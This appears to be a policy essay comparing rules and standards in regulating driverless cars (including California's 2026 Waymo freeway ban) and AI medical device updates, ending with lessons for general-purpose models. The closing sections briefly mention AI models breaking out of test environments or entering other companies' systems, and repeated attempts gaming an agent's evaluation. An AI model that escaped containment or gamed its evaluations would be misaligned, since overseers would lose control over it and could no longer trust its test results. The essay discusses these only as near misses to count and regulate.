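Once a company has driven the miles, the DMV must still decide whether the testing shows that the cars do not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk". The new wording is a standard, and so was the old wording, which required the DMV to be satisfied that the cars "are safe to operate on public roads".

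The company must also submit a safety case, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and lists subjects it must cover, such as remote assistance, maintenance and responses to accidents. Applicants can use the list to prepare, but they can't tell from it how strong the case has to be.

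A fixed list determines when a company with a permit has to apply again. It must do so before it

- changes the level of automation,
- adds a type of road,
- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour,
- adds a geographic area,
- removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog,
- adds a make or model of vehicle, or
- changes the days or hours of operation.

The speed limit on this list is hard to get around by splitting a large increase into smaller ones, because the DMV measures the total increase from the speed on the approved permit. Two increases of 10 miles per hour add up to 20 and require an application.

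The list does not include fleet size or routine software updates. A company could go from 100 cars to 1,000 on the same streets, and have about ten times as many crashes, without filing a new DMV application. The DMV can order a company to reduce its fleet later. It can also suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys driving functions it did not disclose. But an update that makes an existing function worse could reach every car before the DMV learns of it.

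The next table shows which parts of the process depend on fixed criteria.

| Decision | What settles it | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|
| Does a change need approval? | The list of seven changes | Rule |
| Has the company driven enough to apply? | A count of test miles | Rule |
| Should the DMV approve the change? | "Unreasonable risk" | Standard |
| Should it restrict the service immediately? | "Imminent hazard", which the regulations define | Standard |
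| May it suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving system? | Whether such a recall exists | Rule, though the DMV may choose not to act |
| Should it lift a restriction? | Whether the DMV is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem | Standard |

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

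Similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and Waymo paused its freeway rides that month to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It resumed freeway service later in the year. The DMV said the latest incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

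The legal test was whether Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard". The regulations define this as a condition with "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur unless the DMV acts before it can finish investigating. The DMV did not need to show that anyone had been hurt, and it found such a hazard because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway rides outside California, beyond the DMV's authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the five areas affected: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

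The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If Waymo tested its cars at 300 construction zones without an incursion, it could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than about 1 in 100. A fleet that encountered 1,000 construction zones a week might still enter as many as 10 of them. Because the DMV has not published a pass mark, Waymo has to guess whether that would be good enough.

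Waymo may also ask for a hearing, but asking for one does not suspend the restriction. The DMV, which imposed the restriction, would hear this first challenge itself, through its director or an officer the director appoints.

### What a crash-rate rule would have decided

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes over roughly 271 million miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts this record with the DMV's finding.

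These are the company's own figures, but the independent IIHS study supports them. It found that Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the gap was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

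Suppose California had used a fixed rule instead of the "imminent hazard" test. The result would have depended on what the rule measured.

| Hypothetical rule | Result on November 11 |
|---|---|
| A company may keep driving if it crashes less often than human drivers | No restriction |
| It may keep driving in a city if it crashes less than half as often as human drivers there | Waymo leaves San Francisco, including its city streets, but stays on freeways in Los Angeles |
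| It must leave freeways if its cars injure anyone in a work zone | No restriction, unless an earlier incident caused an injury |
| It must leave freeways if its cars enter a closed work zone again after it has reported the problem fixed | Waymo leaves every freeway in California |

A crash-rate rule would have let the cars stay on the freeway because it averages over millions of ordinary miles, and a failure that occurs only in work zones barely affects that average until someone gets hurt. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that driving into closed work zones was harmless. If cars had done so 15 times without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 18%.

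The crash-rate rule takes account of passengers who would be safer in a driverless car. The hazard test leaves them out, because the definition of an imminent hazard does not mention them. Some passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. On Waymo's figures, moving a million miles to human drivers would cause about three more injury crashes. The true number for freeways is probably lower, since freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Still, a long ban could hurt more passengers than the number of workers it protects.

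The DMV's decision nevertheless looks reasonable. It removed the cars only from the type of road where the problem had recurred, and only after an earlier fix had failed. But it could have written the fourth rule in the table after the incidents in May. The DMV's own application form already requires companies to list conditions in which their cars can't drive reliably, and the regulations name construction zones as an example. With a written rule in June, Waymo would have known how much depended on the fix before it put its cars back on the freeway. Other companies can now read the November decision as a precedent, though they still don't know whether two incursions would have been enough.

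### Agreeing on a device's changes in advance

California's list of changes leaves out software updates, which are the main concern with AI medical devices. In the US, the maker of an FDA-cleared device must usually make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a standard, and the maker is the first to apply it. A maker that retrains its software every few months would have to apply it each time and might need many new reviews.

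In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a maker and the FDA agree in advance on certain changes and how to test them. The FDA had already accepted one in February 2020, for Caption Health software that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

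1. The maker lists the changes it intends to make. The guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test and that keep the device within its intended use.
2. For each change, the maker writes a protocol. It covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.
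4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the maker later makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. If it fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
6. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review. So, in general, does a change to the plan itself.

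A 2019 FDA discussion paper gave the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained software passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. But if the new version turns out to also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review before advertising this ability, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

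The plan turns a standard into a rule for one device. The FDA uses its judgment once, on the plan, and the maker then applies fixed tests to each update. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan adds $200,000 to the cost of the first review but avoids later submissions that would each cost $80,000, including delay. The plan pays for itself at the third update. A maker that updates its software every four months would recover the cost in a year, while one that abandons the planned updates after the first would lose most of the money.

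The maker drafts the plan, much as large AI developers draft their own frameworks under California's frontier law. But here the regulator must approve it, so the maker can't loosen a pass mark on its own when an update fails, as a company that controls its own limits could.

Outsiders can't easily tell how specific the authorised plans are. The guidance recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes and the testing, but normally only the maker and the FDA see the full protocol. A summary that says the maker will "improve performance with new data" could describe a plan with strict numerical limits or a vague one.

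### How small losses add up

A sequence of updates can pass every test and still make a device worse. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes, and the plan accepts any update that lowers that rate by no more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. After five updates, the program could detect only 80% of strokes. The maker can prevent this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

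Repeated attempts weaken this gate too, as they did the coding agent's trial. If a useless update has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a maker that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, simulated repeated updates under different approval policies. Policies that did not control the overall error rate regularly led to gradual deterioration, while those that did limited the deterioration and still approved most of the useful updates.

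A plan therefore needs rules for the whole series of updates, such as a limit on how often the maker may reuse the same test data. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that makers keep test data separate from training data. A maker could still learn a lot about a hidden test set by testing many versions on it, so data from new patients is a better safeguard, though it costs more.

### Comparing the two gates with the theory

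| | Driverless cars in California | Medical devices with a change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Similar requests | A few companies, each asking for a few large expansions | Many small updates to one device |
| Useful life of the measure | Crashes per mile can last for years, but a minimum mileage weakens as fleets grow | The share of strokes detected lasts as long as patients and scanners stay similar |
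| Easiest way to game it | Drive the test miles on easy roads | Test many versions and release a lucky one |
| What the regulator wrote | Rules for when to apply, standards for approval | A standard for approving the plan, rules for each update |

The cost model depends on the number of requests rather than miles driven, which helps explain why California still makes its main decision under a standard. Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles, but it seldom requests anything as large as freeway access. Few other companies have requested that access, so a detailed rule about freeway driving would have settled very few requests. Construction zones come up every day, so under the theory a written rule suits them better.

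The FDA receives far more requests, and by mid-2025 it had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. But a program that finds strokes on a brain scan and one that reads heart rhythms raise different questions, so there may be only a few similar requests for each kind of device. The change plans cover updates to a single device, which are much more alike. Both fields fit the prediction fairly well if one counts only similar requests, but two examples can't rule out other explanations. For example, regulators may also keep standards for the big decisions because they don't want to be bound by a number if something goes wrong.

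Gaming is a moderate problem in both fields. The DMV requires test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", the conditions in which the cars are meant to work, but it does not say how many must be on freeways or near construction. A company could drive most of the required miles on quiet streets, and it would be up to the DMV to notice. The company would gain little, because the DMV still judges the safety case, and police officers and passengers will soon see how the cars behave.

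### What does not carry over to general-purpose models

Miles of driving are fairly uniform, at least on the same type of road. Requests to a general-purpose model can range from recipes to help with a virus, so harm per million requests is a poor measure of danger unless someone first sorts the requests. Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers, and stroke software with diagnoses that doctors later confirm, but nobody has a comparable benchmark for how much a model helps with weapons.

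Rare harms are also harder to measure. Waymo has had about 185 injury crashes, enough to estimate its injury-crash rate to within roughly 14%. If a model would contribute to one catastrophe every ten years, its developer would most likely observe none in the first year and learn almost nothing from that. People who might misuse a model look for its weak points and share them, so a good record last year may not continue.

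Change plans depend on a device having a definite intended use. The FDA can tell that predicting instability is a new use because the maker asked for permission to sell an alarm. A general-purpose model has no definite intended use, and its developer often discovers new abilities after training. A plan that allowed any update within the model's intended use would therefore allow nearly any update.

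The coding agent with five clients is closer to a medical device. It has one job, and its reviewer can count its harmful actions. A change plan could let its maker replace the underlying model whenever the new version took at most 2 harmful actions in 10,000 fresh tasks and did no worse than the original agent on database work. The maker would have to apply again if it wanted the agent to run clients' servers as well.

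Developers of general-purpose models could also act on near misses. They can count each time a model breaks out of a test environment or enters another company's systems, even if nobody is hurt, much as the DMV counted cars in closed work zones. It is easy to see how a car in a work zone could hit a road crew, but much less clear how many escapes from a test environment precede a catastrophe, or whether the most dangerous model would have any on its record. A rule that stopped deployment after a second escape would be easy to apply, but its author would have little evidence for setting the limit at two.
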